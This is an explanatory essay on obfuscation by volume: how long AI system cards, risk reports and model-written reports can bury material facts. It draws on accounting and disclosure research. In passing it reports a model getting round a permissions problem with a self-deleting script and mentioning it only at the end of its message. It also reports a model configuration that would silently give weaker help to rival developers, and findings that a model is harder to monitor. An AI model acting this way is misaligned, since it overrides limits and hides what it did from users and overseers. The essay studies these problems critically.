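# Obfuscation by volume in AI system cards, disclosures and model explanations

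## What is obfuscation by volume?

Obfuscation by volume means making a true, published fact hard to find or weigh by surrounding it with a lot of other text. The publisher doesn't lie or leave anything out. Accounting standard-setters wrote a version of this concern into their rules for company accounts in 2018. The concern has come up again because AI companies now publish safety documents hundreds of pages long, and AI models write long explanations and reports of their own work.

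One example is Anthropic's 319-page *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one language model. On page 215, a long quotation from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, includes the conclusion that Mythos 5 "will be harder to monitor" than other Anthropic models. AISI meant both reading the model's reasoning and watching its actions, and added that the trend could undermine current safety measures if nobody intervenes. This conclusion does not appear in the executive summary on pages 3 and 4 or the list of key alignment findings on pages 99 to 101. The closest statement in the summary is that the model's reasoning text is "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret". Anthropic partly agreed with AISI, saying it thought Mythos 5 was probably harder to monitor than its recent Opus models, but about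 as easy as Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, or slightly easier.

A reader starting from the first page would need a little over five hours to reach that sentence on page 215, assuming 350 words a page and 240 words a minute, an ordinary adult pace for non-fiction. On the same assumptions, the whole card is about 111,650 words and takes 7 hours 45 minutes. The figure of 350 words a page is probably too high, since many pages hold charts, but the text runs to about 582,000 characters, which at six characters a word is still 97,000 words, or nearly seven hours of reading. In half an hour, a reader gets through 21 pages, or 6 per cent of the total. The executive summary takes three or four minutes.

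Hardly anyone reads a system card at an even pace. The seven-page table of contents lists the AISI monitorability findings by name, so readers who want them can turn straight to them. The card's length is a problem for readers who don't know there is anything to look for.

### The documents

The shortest document at issue is the model card, in which a developer describes a model's uses, test results and limits for people who may want to use it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.2 million of them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The median card had about 238 words, which is one minute's reading. (The longest had about 2.8 million.)

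A system card is the much longer document in which a company reports capability and safety tests when it releases a model. Company staff write it, with contributions from outside testers, and its readers include researchers, journalists, customers and officials. A risk report is an argued assessment of how much danger a company's models pose. Anthropic's risk report covers all its models and safeguards together, while each system card covers one new model and whatever it changes in the last assessment. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August 2026 edition has 186 pages, which would take four and a half hours to read at the same pace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next pair of models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, was published on 1 September.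 Anyone following Anthropic had two system cards and a risk report to read in twelve weeks.

AI models produce the other two kinds of text. A chain of thought is what a reasoning model writes before its answer. Developers read it, and so do automated monitors looking for misbehaviour. An agent report is a model's account of a task it has carried out, written for the person who assigned it. In one test Anthropic describes, Mythos 5 got around a permissions problem by adding a script that would later delete itself. It disclosed the script in its final message to the user, but a user who stopped reading before that line would have missed the most important thing in the message.

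No single document suits all these readers. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed formats and 21 empirical studies. They point out that a dense technical report of 50 pages or more can be valuable to AI researchers but inaccessible to everyone else. Whether a document is too long therefore depends on who is reading it.

### Four conditions

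A fact is obfuscated by volume, for a given reader, when four things hold:

1. The fact is true, and the publisher has published it.
2. It is material, meaning that it would change a reasonable reader's judgement or decision.
3. The surrounding text raises the reader's processing cost, the time and effort it takes to find, understand and weigh the fact.
4. A shorter or better ordered document would leave the same reader better informed.

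Most of the arguments are about the second condition. On page 52 of the same card, for example, Anthropic discloses that technical errors "led to accidental chain-of-thought supervision" during training. This means the process that scored the model's work could also see its reasoning, so training may have taught the model to write reasoning that scores well. The AI safety group Redwood Research had discussed the same kind of error in earlier models. Its essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such errors significantly reduce confidence that the reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave, but concedes that Anthropic's overall risk argument currently relies little on readable reasoning. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore material to someone deciding how far to trust a monitor, but much less so to someone who only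 wants to know whether the overall risk rating still holds.

The fourth condition separates obfuscation from plain difficulty. Some subjects need many pages, and if no rearrangement would help readers, length is not the reason they miss the fact. "Better informed" has to cover the other material facts too, since an editor can make any one finding prominent by deleting the rest. The AISI conclusion seems to meet the condition easily, because one more line in the key findings would inform readers of it without displacing anything else.

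The nearest thing to an official version of this definition comes from accounting. The IFRS Foundation treats information as material if "omitting, misstating or obscuring it" could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the main users of a company's accounts. The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the foundation's accounting rules, added the word "obscuring" in 2018. One reason it gave, reproduced by New Zealand's standard-setter XRB, was that the old wording ignored the effect of including immaterial information. Under the amended text, set out in Disclosure Hub's *Definition of material* (2018), a company obscures information if it communicates it in a way that has a similar effect on users to omitting or misstating it. The test does not mention motive. The IFRS Foundation's *Definition of Material* (2018) lists five examples: vague language, scattering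 a matter across the accounts, lumping unlike items together, splitting like items apart, and hiding material information among immaterial information. Scattering and hiding are obfuscation by volume, and splitting can be, but the other two are different ways of obscuring information.

### Neighbouring practices

Omission leaves the material fact out altogether, so even a careful reader cannot find it. In August 2026, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) listed questions about security incidents that Anthropic had not fully answered, such as which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs had covered.

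Redaction removes text visibly, so the reader at least knows where the gap is. For example, the contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists an appendix as "Appendix redacted". Sometimes an outsider has read the missing text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) justified redactions on the grounds that some text would help people misuse the models and some was commercially sensitive.

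A false statement fails the first condition, even if it is a mistake. The earlier system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a score of 16.53 on a test of how much a model can speed up the training of another model, but Anthropic's own analysis had found 22.33. Anthropic gives the correct figure in a footnote on page 50 of the Mythos 5 card, where readers are unlikely to look for a fact about Sonnet 4.6, so the correction may itself be a small case of burial.

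A vague disclosure states a fact without the detail readers need to judge its importance. The sentence on page 52 is also somewhat vague. It gives the extent of the training error only as "a small fraction of episodes", whereas for Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research, Anthropic had given a figure of around 8 per cent. Difficult language makes each sentence harder to understand, however short the document is. The rare passages of Mythos 5's reasoning that Anthropic calls "almost completely illegible" would be just as illegible in a one-page document. Readability formulas such as the Fog index, which scores sentence length and long words, measure difficult language and don't account for a clear sentence being on page 215.

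### Padding, burial and dilution

Padding is text that could be cut without losing information, such as repetition, boilerplate and passages carried over from the last edition. It doesn't require any intent to mislead. Winecoff and Bogen cite studies in which practitioners short of time reused text from existing documentation, even when that text described a different system. A long document may also contain almost no padding. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) complained that the August 2026 Risk Report was another 186 pages to read, but judged almost all of the material meaningfully new.

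Burial means putting important information where readers are likely to miss it, and it can happen even in a document without padding. The same Risk Report is a good recent example. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months, the filters that should stop Claude models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic reviewed the traffic, found no clearly concerning misuse and thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. But it retrospectively raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low", and it now thinks other undiscovered gaps are more likely. The report put all this in Section 4. Most press coverage led with a different change, the higher rating for misalignment,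 which is the risk that models act against their developers' intentions.

Dilution means listing one major risk among many minor ones without giving the reader a way to rank them. Lists of risk factors in company filings are commonly suspected of it. According to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), recent annual filings by Fortune 500 companies contain an average of 13 pages of risk-related content. Dilution also occurs in system cards, in a mild form. The key alignment findings for Mythos 5 are listed as thirteen main bullet points, and the one about reckless or destructive actions appears at the same level as the one about the model's choices in Newcomb-like problems, a family of philosophical puzzles about prediction and choice.

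It is useful to distinguish these forms because they have different remedies. An editor can fix padding by cutting text, and burial by moving a sentence forward. Fixing dilution requires someone to rank the points by importance, a judgement that a company may prefer not to make in public.

### Effect and intent

All four conditions concern effect. Whether anyone wanted the reader to miss the fact is a separate question, and it needs different evidence.

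The best evidence of effect is a reader test, which measures what people or AI systems know after reading a document under set conditions. One group reads the document as published and another reads a reordered version for the same amount of time, and both are then asked about the material fact. Page numbers and press coverage are weaker evidence, because specialists read differently from everyone else and then tell them what they found. The cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentioned the filter gap, and what it called a "quiet retroactive downgrade", the day after publication. Similarly, the first version of the Mythos 5 card, in June, disclosed that Fable 5 would silently give weaker help to people building rival frontier models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, passed the detail on within a day, crediting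 another reader, Jonathon Ready, and Anthropic dropped the policy after an outcry from researchers. This counterexample is slightly weaker than it looks, since the passage was in the card's introduction. The filter gap is a better one, because it was well inside a long report and a specialist still found it within a day.

Evidence of intent would come from drafts, internal messages and editing decisions, or from a pattern across many documents, such as bad news regularly appearing deeper in the text than good news. A single instance proves very little. In the monitoring case, most of the available signs suggest that Anthropic was not trying to conceal anything. It quoted AISI's conclusion under a heading that names the institute, and Redwood Research criticized the training errors but thanked the company for reporting them.

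Carelessness about placement is more plausible. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the card's alignment section, along with access to internal discussions. It asked the model whether the draft misrepresented anything, excluded important concerns or "otherwise falls short in some important regard", but not whether a reader would find the important parts. The model's review correctly described AISI's findings as "presented in full, including their most critical conclusions", but that doesn't show that readers would reach page 215.

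Intent is less clear when a model writes the text. Researchers can instead check whether training rewarded length, and whether the model writes more when its work has gone badly.

### Two hard cases

The Mythos 5 card ends with a long appendix that specialists need, which includes the question-by-question results of welfare interviews with the model. It adds perhaps twenty minutes to a full reading. Cutting it would leave specialists worse informed and wouldn't help general readers, who can stop before it, so the fourth condition fails and the appendix is harmless. If a material fact appeared only there, the same pages would still be good documentation for specialists but would be obfuscation for everyone else, which makes it hard to give a whole document a single score.

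If the first page of a long document states the material fact and gives it proper weight, the fact isn't buried, even if another 300 pages follow. Accuracy alone is not enough, though. The remark about denser reasoning text in the Mythos 5 summary is accurate, but few readers would infer from it that a government institute had also found the model harder to monitor by its actions. Readers also have to take the first page on trust, because checking it means reading the rest. When Anthropic published the card on 9 June, the executive summary rated the alignment risk "low", while Section 2.4 on page 52 rated it "very low". The company corrected the summary on 25 June. The error overstated the risk as Anthropic saw it, so it gives little reason to suspect deception, but for sixteen days anyone who relied on the summary had the wrong rating.

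## Why would length mislead a suspicious reader?

A reader who distrusts a company can treat length as a warning sign, reasoning that a company with nothing to hide would have put the important points on one page. Between 1978 and 1981, the economists Kip Viscusi, Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom worked out an argument, called unravelling, that this kind of suspicion should force nearly everyone to be clear. If the argument held for long documents, obfuscation by volume would hardly ever work.

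### The unravelling argument

Suppose that every sender has a quality from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and wants readers to believe it is high. Senders can't lie, but they can choose to be clear or unclear. The argument then goes like this:

1. Readers who know nothing else about an unclear sender assume the average, 5.5. Senders with a quality of 6 or more lose by this, so they choose to be clear.
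2. The unclear senders now range from 1 to 5, and readers lower their estimate to 3. Senders with 4 or 5 become clear as well.
3. The estimate falls to 2, and senders with 3 become clear. It falls to 1.5, and senders with 2 follow.
4. Only senders with a quality of 1 remain. They would gain nothing by being clear, and readers are right to assume the worst about anyone who isn't.

In the original version of the argument, being unclear meant saying nothing, but the same reasoning applies when it means writing 300 pages, as long as readers can see the length and know the sender could have written less.

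But Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, review evidence from healthcare, education and finance and conclude that unravelling often fails to occur. One reason, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985, is that some senders have no information to disclose, so senders with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Long documents raise a different problem because the argument assumes that reading takes no time or effort.

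### When reading has a cost

*Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors’ Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic, 2019) divides the cost of processing a company disclosure into three parts: learning that the disclosure exists (awareness), extracting the information from it (acquisition), and working out what that information implies (integration).

Each of these weakens unravelling at a different point. A reader who doesn't know that a report should cover a subject won't notice that the passage about it is hard to find, and so has no reason to become suspicious. A company with good news gets little credit for stating it clearly if nobody reads the statement, which removes the incentive behind the first step of the argument. A reader who does find a technical result may not be able to tell whether it is good or bad. Blankespoor and colleagues add that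 even mandatory disclosure becomes partly voluntary when managers can influence how much investors learn from it.

Length can mislead even careful readers. They have limited time and other documents to read, so it can be sensible for them to stop reading one while they are still suspicious of it.

Bloomfield (2002), in *The "incomplete revelation hypothesis" and financial reporting*, applied this reasoning to share prices. The efficient markets hypothesis, in its usual form, holds that prices fully reflect all publicly available information. Bloomfield proposed instead that prices reflect a statistic less fully when it is harder to extract from public data. The logic goes back to Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980. An investor will spend a day on the footnotes only if there is money to be made from what they contain. If the price already reflected the footnotes, nobody would study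 them, and the information could never have reached the price. So enough of the information must stay out of the price to pay investors for finding it. Bloomfield derived the hypothesis from models with rational investors, so a fact can be public and partly unknown without anybody making a mistake.

The hypothesis concerns markets, where a diligent reader can trade on a discovery. Someone who finds an important sentence deep in a system card usually can't, so the incentive to look is probably weaker. However, the specialists who found Anthropic's filter gap within a day evidently had other reasons to look.

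Disclosure rules can make the inference even harder. Bloomfield argued in *A Pragmatic Approach to More Efficient Corporate Disclosure* (2012) that regulations push firms to publish anything that might be relevant and do nothing to discourage material that adds little. Under such rules, a report may be long only because the company's lawyers were cautious.

### What thirty pages can tell a reader

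Suppose a document has 300 pages, one of which contains the bad news, and a reader picks 30 pages at random. The chance of finding the passage is 30/300, or 10 per cent. If the sender repeats it on k different pages, the chance is approximately

1 − (1 − 30/300)^k = 1 − 0.9^k.

With three copies, the reader has a 27 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Seven copies raise the chance to slightly better than even, and 22 raise it to 90 per cent. The reader is more likely to see a single copy on a page that everyone reads than to see any of those 22.

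A suspicious reader treats length as a sign of bad news. Out of 1,000 senders, 200 have bad news, and 80 per cent of those write at length, which makes 160 long documents. Of the other 800 senders, 40 per cent write at length, which makes 320. Seeing a long document therefore raises the probability of bad news from 20 per cent to 160 out of 480, or one third. Sampling 30 pages would reveal the bad news in only 16 of the 160 bad documents, so if the reader samples that many and finds nothing, the probability falls only to 144 out of 464, or 31 per cent.

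The reader was right to be suspicious, and 45 minutes of reading has barely changed the odds. To get back to the original 20 per cent, the reader would have to read 150 pages without finding anything, which takes over three and a half hours at an ordinary pace.

These results depend on who writes at length. If the two percentages are swapped, so that length is mostly a sign of thoroughness, a long document lowers the probability of bad news to 11 per cent and a short one raises it.

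| Senders who write at length | Bad news, given a long document | After 30 pages with nothing found | Bad news, given a short document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of those with bad news, 40% of others | 33% | 31% | 8% |
| 60% of both | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% of those with bad news, 80% of others | 11% | 10% | 43% |

A reader who sees only the length can't tell which row applies. Random sampling is also a simplification, because a contents page can raise the chance of finding a passage well above 10 per cent, and a sender who knows which pages people skip can lower it.

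The percentages in the first row might not be stable either. Senders without bad news attract much less suspicion if they write briefly, so they have a reason to shorten their documents. As they do, length becomes stronger evidence of bad news, and unravelling begins again. The percentages can stay stable only if some honest senders have a good reason to write at length.

Aghamolla and Smith (2022) model such a reason in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*. A manager must disclose some news, either simply, in informative detail, or with irrelevant detail that obscures it. All investors understand the simple version and can see whether a disclosure is complex, but only sophisticated investors can understand the complex versions or tell them apart. In equilibrium, managers with very good news give informative detail so that investors fully appreciate it, managers with very bad news obfuscate,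 and those in between disclose theirs simply. The two extremes therefore look alike to an ordinary investor, a pattern that Aghamolla and Smith also report in company filings. Under some conditions, share prices react better on average to complex disclosures than to simple ones. To avoid unravelling, the model has to assume some chance that a manager can't freely choose the format, for instance because of regulation.

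Many earlier models assume naive consumers who overlook a fee or compare products on only one feature, but some assume fully rational consumers. For example, Glenn Ellison and Alexander Wolitzky showed in 2012 that firms can gain by making prices slower to find, because shoppers stop searching sooner when it takes more effort.

### An experiment with truthful reports

In real documents, it is hard to separate necessary length from strategic length. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, avoided this problem with a laboratory game in which complexity served no purpose except to make reading harder. In the main sessions, 294 people, all 25 or younger and mostly undergraduates, played 30 rounds each. Every round, the computer paired them at random and made one the sender and the other the receiver.

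The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and chose a report length from 1 to 20. The computer generated that many whole numbers between −10 and 10, which always added up to the secret number. At length 1 the receiver saw the secret number itself. At length 20 the receiver had 60 seconds to add up 20 positive and negative numbers without paper or a calculator. Every report was true and complete, and the sender controlled only how much work it took to read. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, and both sides knew this.

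Unravelling predicts a simple report for every secret number above 1, but senders kept their reports to five numbers or fewer in only 43 per cent of rounds, and used 15 or more in 38 per cent. They chose these long reports over 70 per cent of the time when the secret number was 1 or 2, and 9 per cent of the time when it was 10.

Receivers' guesses were off by an average of 0.2 with short reports and 1.1 with very long ones. Their guesses were also too high on average, which benefited the senders. At length 20, the average secret number was 3.5 and the average guess was 4.1. Part of this gap arose because receivers ran out of time in about a tenth of these rounds and the computer then guessed at random. Excluding those rounds reduces the upward bias from 0.66 to 0.48. The median guess was correct for every secret number, so long reports misled a minority of receivers badly and most very little.

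A receiver who guessed 2 when the number was 1 lost 8 units of the game's currency, or about five cents, while the sender gained 25. Jin and colleagues estimate that senders holding a 2 raised their expected payoffs, through their choices of length, 71 per cent above what unravelling would have given them. They put receivers' loss at about 31 per cent, but this probably overstates how much they lost to complexity. The calculation seems to be based on the report's length and not the numbers in it, and it gives nearly the same loss, 30 per cent, for short reports, which receivers read almost perfectly.

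After each round, both players saw the secret number, the report length and the guess. This helped receivers somewhat, and their average miss on very long reports fell from 1.3 in the first ten rounds to 1.0 in the last ten. But senders also learned to lengthen their reports when the number was 1 and shorten them when it was 10. In separate sessions without feedback, 66 people made mistakes of about the same size. The same researchers had earlier run a similar game in which senders could stay silent, and repeated feedback brought those players close to full unravelling. Receivers only have to learn once what silence means, but they have to work out a new sum for each long report.

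### Why receivers guessed too high

The researchers considered two explanations. Receivers may be naive and fail to realise that senders use long reports to hide low numbers, or they may be overconfident and trust their own reading too much. A receiver who quickly adds up 20 numbers and gets 7 should suspect an arithmetic error, since senders seldom use a report that long for a 7, but an overconfident receiver guesses 7 anyway.

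Few players were naive. After the game, only 12.6 per cent overestimated the average secret number behind the longest reports. Their average estimate was 2.5 and the true average was 3.6, yet their guesses for such reports during the game had averaged 4.2. So they were more suspicious than they needed to be and still guessed too high. Overconfidence was more common than naivety. Of the 160 people who also took a four-question addition test, 34 per cent thought they had got more answers right than they had.

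Jin and colleagues then simulated receivers who knew how often each number came with a very long report but made ordinary arithmetic errors. For secret numbers from 1 to 3, these receivers guessed 0.71 too high, and real receivers guessed 0.77 too high. Nobody can guess below 1, so errors about the lowest numbers mostly push guesses upwards. Senders with the worst news would therefore have gained from long reports even if receivers had no bias. The evidence for bias comes from the middle numbers, 4 to 7, where real receivers guessed slightly too high and the simulated ones too low. Adding naivety to the simulation barely narrowed that gap, while adding overconfidence nearly closed it.

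The task was very different from reading a safety report. Players had to add up every number, whereas someone looking for one sentence in a report can skip most pages or search for a keyword. The players were also young, played for cents and had no reputation to protect. The researchers say it is an open question whether overconfidence matters as much when the difficulty lies in language.

Receivers also had to read alone. Outside the laboratory, journalists and analysts read for other people, and Blankespoor and colleagues find compelling evidence that journalists and data providers reduce the work investors must do to process disclosures. But these intermediaries are short of time too. One study in their review found that chief executives took advantage of overstretched journalists, who tend to paste quotations from company press releases into their articles.

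## Do companies with bad news write longer reports?

In the laboratory game, senders with low numbers chose the longest reports. Real companies with bad news also write longer reports, but only slightly, and some of the difference may not be an attempt to hide anything. Most of the evidence comes from the 10-K, the annual report that US public companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Each 10-K states the company's earnings, so researchers can compare how well a company did with how much it wrote.

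### Losses and length

*Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence* (Li, 2008) was the first large comparison. Most earlier studies had looked at 50 companies or fewer, and their results conflicted. The figures here come from Li's 2006 draft, which covers 55,719 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2004. Li removed the tables and headings, counted the remaining words and calculated each report's Fog index. The median report had 23,122 words, which would take a little over an hour and a half to read.

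Large, young or volatile companies tend to write more whatever their results, so Li adjusted for these and other features, including industry and recent mergers. These differences remained:

| Comparison | Difference in length | Difference in Fog index |
|---|---|---|
| Loss instead of profit | 20% more words | 0.16 higher |
| Earnings fell instead of rising | 5% more growth in length since last year | 0.09 more growth since last year |
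| Earnings at the 25th percentile instead of the 75th | 6% more words | 0.05 higher |

A loss therefore adds about 4,700 words, or 20 minutes of reading, to the median report. The difference in the Fog index is much less noticeable, equivalent to adding less than half a word to each sentence.

Li calls these effects statistically significant but economically small. Adding earnings to the statistical model of the Fog index improved its fit by 0.00. Length also varies for many other reasons, above all company size, and the middle half of the reports ran from about 15,000 to 37,000 words. Length alone is therefore a weak indicator of losses. If the 20 per cent gap is taken at face value and the logarithm of length follows a bell curve, a random loss-making company's report would be longer than a random profitable company's about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if length were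 unrelated to losses.

The extra length was more pronounced in the notes to the financial statements than in the management discussion, where managers describe the year in their own words. The harder language was mostly in the management discussion. Li suggests that managers may use long notes to put investors off. But companies also have to explain write-downs and renegotiated loans in the notes, so the notes could easily grow in a bad year without anyone wanting to deter readers.

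Vismaya and Padmakumari (2022) found a similar pattern in India, where companies that performed better between 2016 and 2020 had more readable reports.

### Profits that do not last

A manager gains little by hiding a loss in a long report when the loss appears as a number in the accounts. Li reasoned that managers have more to gain from hiding what will happen next, so Li looked at how long good earnings last. If the persistence of profits is 0.8, for example, each dollar of profit this year predicts 80 cents next year.

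Among profitable companies, persistence was 0.05 lower, or five cents in the dollar, at the 75th percentile of report length than at the 25th. Between the same percentiles of the Fog index, it was 0.05 lower after one year and 0.07 lower after two. These effects are about as large as that of accruals, the gap between reported profit and cash received, which accountants already treat as a warning sign. Report length is therefore a weak guide to whether a company made money this year, but a somewhat better guide to whether its profit will last.

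There is also some evidence about motive. The link between hard-to-read language and short-lived profits was stronger at companies whose executives held more unexercised stock options and so had more to gain from delaying bad news. The corresponding result for length was statistically weaker.

Concealment does not explain other results well. If managers wrote long reports to hide bad news, the longest reports should have come from companies whose losses were going to continue. Li found no clear evidence of this, and the one significant result for length was in the opposite direction. Neither length nor Fog predicted share returns over the following four years, which suggests that investors had already understood whatever the difficult reports implied. Li concedes that the benefit to managers "remains a puzzle".

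### Is bad news just harder to explain?

The journal published Li's article with a commentary, *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"* (Bloomfield, 2008), which weighed several explanations and followed one company's 10-Ks over three years to see what made them long. As Goncalves, Gaio and Ramos (2022) summarise it, managers may be obfuscating, or bad news may be harder to communicate. Accounting researchers call the second idea the ontological explanation. A company that had a good year can say that sales rose, but one that closed a factory has to describe the closure, the write-down, the severance costs and what it plans to do next, so even an honest manager would write more.

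Li had raised the same possibility, and tried to reduce the problem by repeating the persistence test on companies with no special items, meaning unusual gains or charges such as a write-down. The results were similar. Excluding companies with special items removes the most obvious reason for a longer explanation, but a company can lose money for complicated reasons without recording any.

A third explanation is that managers take more care to write good news clearly. In *Firm performance, reporting goals, and language choices in narrative disclosures*, Asay, Libby and Rennekamp (2018) ran an experiment in which experienced managers wrote up good or bad results. The bad-news reports were harder to read, but only when the managers had a stronger motive to make themselves look good. Most of the gap came from this extra care with good news, not from deliberate obscuring of bad news. A comparison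 of filings can't distinguish the two behaviours, since both leave bad news harder to read than good. They may affect the reader of a bad-news report in the same way, but a mere lack of extra effort is much weaker evidence of intent.

### Companies that only just did better

To distinguish concealment from the honest difficulty of explaining complicated news, researchers need companies that have good news that is easy to state but also have something to hide. *Earnings management and annual report readability* (Lo, Ramos and Rogo, 2017) identifies a group that comes close, companies likely to have managed their earnings to beat the previous year's. Earnings management means using the discretion that accounting rules allow, such as over when to record a cost, to raise or lower reported profit.

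Suppose a company earned $1.00 a share last year and would have earned 98 cents this year, but its managers postpone some costs and report $1.01. The two explanations now predict different things:

1. The headline is good news, since earnings rose. If good news is inherently easier to explain, the management discussion should be relatively simple.
2. The managers know that the increase is partly artificial and would prefer investors not to look closely. If they obfuscate, the management discussion should be relatively complex.

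Lo and colleagues found that these companies had more complex management discussions. In Li's data, reports generally became easier to read as earnings rose, so the ontological explanation can't easily account for why these companies break the pattern exactly when their managers have a reason to hide something. Ajina, Laouiti and Msolli (2016), in *Guiding through the Fog*, also linked earnings management to less readable reports in a sample of 163 French companies.

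The weak point is identifying the companies, because outsiders can't see which managers postponed costs. Researchers instead use signs such as a rise in earnings of between zero and three cents a share. Some companies really do earn one cent more than last year, but including them by mistake would usually make the effect look smaller, so it probably doesn't explain the finding. A more serious objection is that managed earnings may involve complicated transactions, which would take more words to describe even if nobody meant to confuse readers. The test also used the Fog index, which measures difficult language, so it is only indirect evidence about volume.

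### Separating information from obfuscation

The studies so far do not separate complexity that informs from complexity that obscures. Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018) tried to do this in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, using earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls in which managers give a prepared presentation and then answer analysts' questions. The analysts discuss the same business at the same time and have little reason to obscure it, so their language gives an idea of how complex the discussion needs to be.

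The method works like this:

1. Calculate the Fog index separately for the managers' presentation, the managers' answers and the analysts' questions.
2. Use a regression to predict the managers' score from the analysts' score and from measures of business complexity, such as company size, debt, acquisitions and research spending.
3. Call the predicted score the information component.
4. Call the difference between the actual and predicted scores the obfuscation component.

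If the model predicts a score of 13 for a manager's answers and they score 15, the information component is 13 and the obfuscation component is 2. A manager who speaks more simply than predicted gets a negative obfuscation component.

Bushee and colleagues then compared both components with information asymmetry, which is how much more some traders know than others. They measured it by illiquidity, how far a given amount of trading moves the share price. When traders suspect that others know more, they are less willing to trade, so prices move further. Information complexity was associated with lower asymmetry, and obfuscation complexity with higher asymmetry. Arnold (2018), in a summary for investment professionals, reports that the research covered 60,172 calls and that the obfuscation component was associated with a fall in liquidity of up to 12 per cent.

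Separating the components also resolved an apparent contradiction. Before the split, complex presentations were associated with more information asymmetry and complex answers with less, as if managers obscured things in their scripts and explained them when questioned. After it, presentations and answers showed the same pattern. The results also held when the researchers controlled for the number of words, so a study of length alone might not give the same answer.

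"Obfuscation" is a strong name for whatever a regression fails to predict, which includes personal speaking style and chance. When a follow-up study repeated the split on 71,648 calls, the model explained only 7 per cent of the variation in presentations and 21 per cent in answers, and the rest counted as obfuscation. Speaking a foreign language can also make a manager's language more complex. Brochet, Naranjo and Yu (2012) studied calls that non-US companies held in English, and found more complex language where the home country's language barrier was higher. Markets reacted less to the complex calls, even though struggling with English grammar isn't an attempt to hide anything.

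The evidence on harm is mixed. A University of Alabama dissertation, *The long-term consequences of disclosure complexity on a firm's information environment*, found that companies with complex disclosures had a relatively better information environment in the long run. This makes more sense if much of the complexity is informative, as Aghamolla and Smith's model predicts for companies with very good news.

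### Do listeners notice?

Bushee and Huang (2024) used the same split in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*. They found that obfuscation predicted lower earnings growth after the call and that informative complexity predicted higher growth.

The effects were small. An earlier draft analysed almost 30,000 calls from 2006 to 2016. When the obfuscation component of the presentation was one standard deviation higher, growth in operating income was lower, on average, by 0.12 per cent of the company's assets. Average growth was 0.5 per cent of assets, with a standard deviation of 5.8. The link was about three times as strong among companies that had beaten earlier earnings by no more than three cents a share, which supports Lo and colleagues' interpretation of that group.

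Analysts lowered their forecasts after obfuscation and raised them after informative complexity. Investors marked shares down promptly after obfuscation but reacted late to informative complexity, typically once the first analyst reports came out. The delay disappeared when professional investors had asked questions on the call.

Obfuscation didn't fool listeners about whether the news was good or bad, but it left them less well informed. The draft found that after managers gave obfuscating answers, analysts' forecasts became less accurate and analysts disagreed with each other more. They could tell that something was probably wrong but not how bad it was, like the suspicious reader who samples 30 pages of a 300-page report.

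### When plain language adds words

A high complexity score can also come from technical terms that save time. Barth, Mansouri and Wöbbeking (2025), in *Information Flow and Market Efficiency*, used a glossary of more than 8,500 entries to count financial jargon in managers' answers on 137,144 calls by US companies. Jargon made up about 6 per cent of the words. Calls with more jargon led to more trading and, briefly, to narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, both signs that traders had understood the news quickly. The effect on the price gap disappeared within 30 days, so avoiding jargon seemed only to delay information.

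Barth and colleagues also studied the effects of the Plain Writing Act of 2010, a US law meant mainly for government agencies that they argue also influenced companies through the SEC. After the law, US managers used less jargon compared with managers elsewhere. But their answers to financial questions became longer because they added plain-language explanations to the precise terms, and their Fog scores did not fall. The researchers conclude that the law made markets less efficient. This is harder to establish than the change in wording, because their estimate compares US calls before and after October 2010 and could reflect anything else that changed in those years.

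Nearly everyone on an earnings call is a specialist. A member of the public might need the longer answer, even if the extra words are padding for an analyst.

### From filings to system cards

The main lesson for AI companies is that readers need something to compare a long system card with, because a more capable model may legitimately need more tests and more pages. Outside testers such as METR and AISI write about the same models and have less reason to flatter them, so they could provide that comparison, as analysts do on earnings calls. The comparison would be imperfect, since the company usually decides what outsiders can see. Earnings calls have a milder version of this problem, because analysts ask more complex questions when managers engage with them.

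Lo and colleagues' test is harder to apply to AI models. The obvious equivalent of a company that just beats last year's earnings is a model that scores just below the level at which its developer has promised stronger safeguards. But a one-cent rise in profit is no harder to explain than a ten-cent rise, whereas a borderline safety result needs more explanation than a clear one, so a careful developer might also discuss it at length.

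Sample size is another obstacle. A researcher would need roughly 200 documents with bad news and 200 with good news to have a good chance of detecting a difference in length as large as the one Li found between loss-making and profitable companies. At Anthropic's recent pace of three documents in twelve weeks, a single company would take about 30 years to produce 400.

Investors can also turn to other sources when a report is hard to read, which partly defeats the purpose of obfuscating. The American Accounting Association (2017) describes an experiment in which less readable reports made the 203 participants rely more on outside information. Readers of a system card often have no outside source for tests that a company ran on its own unreleased models.

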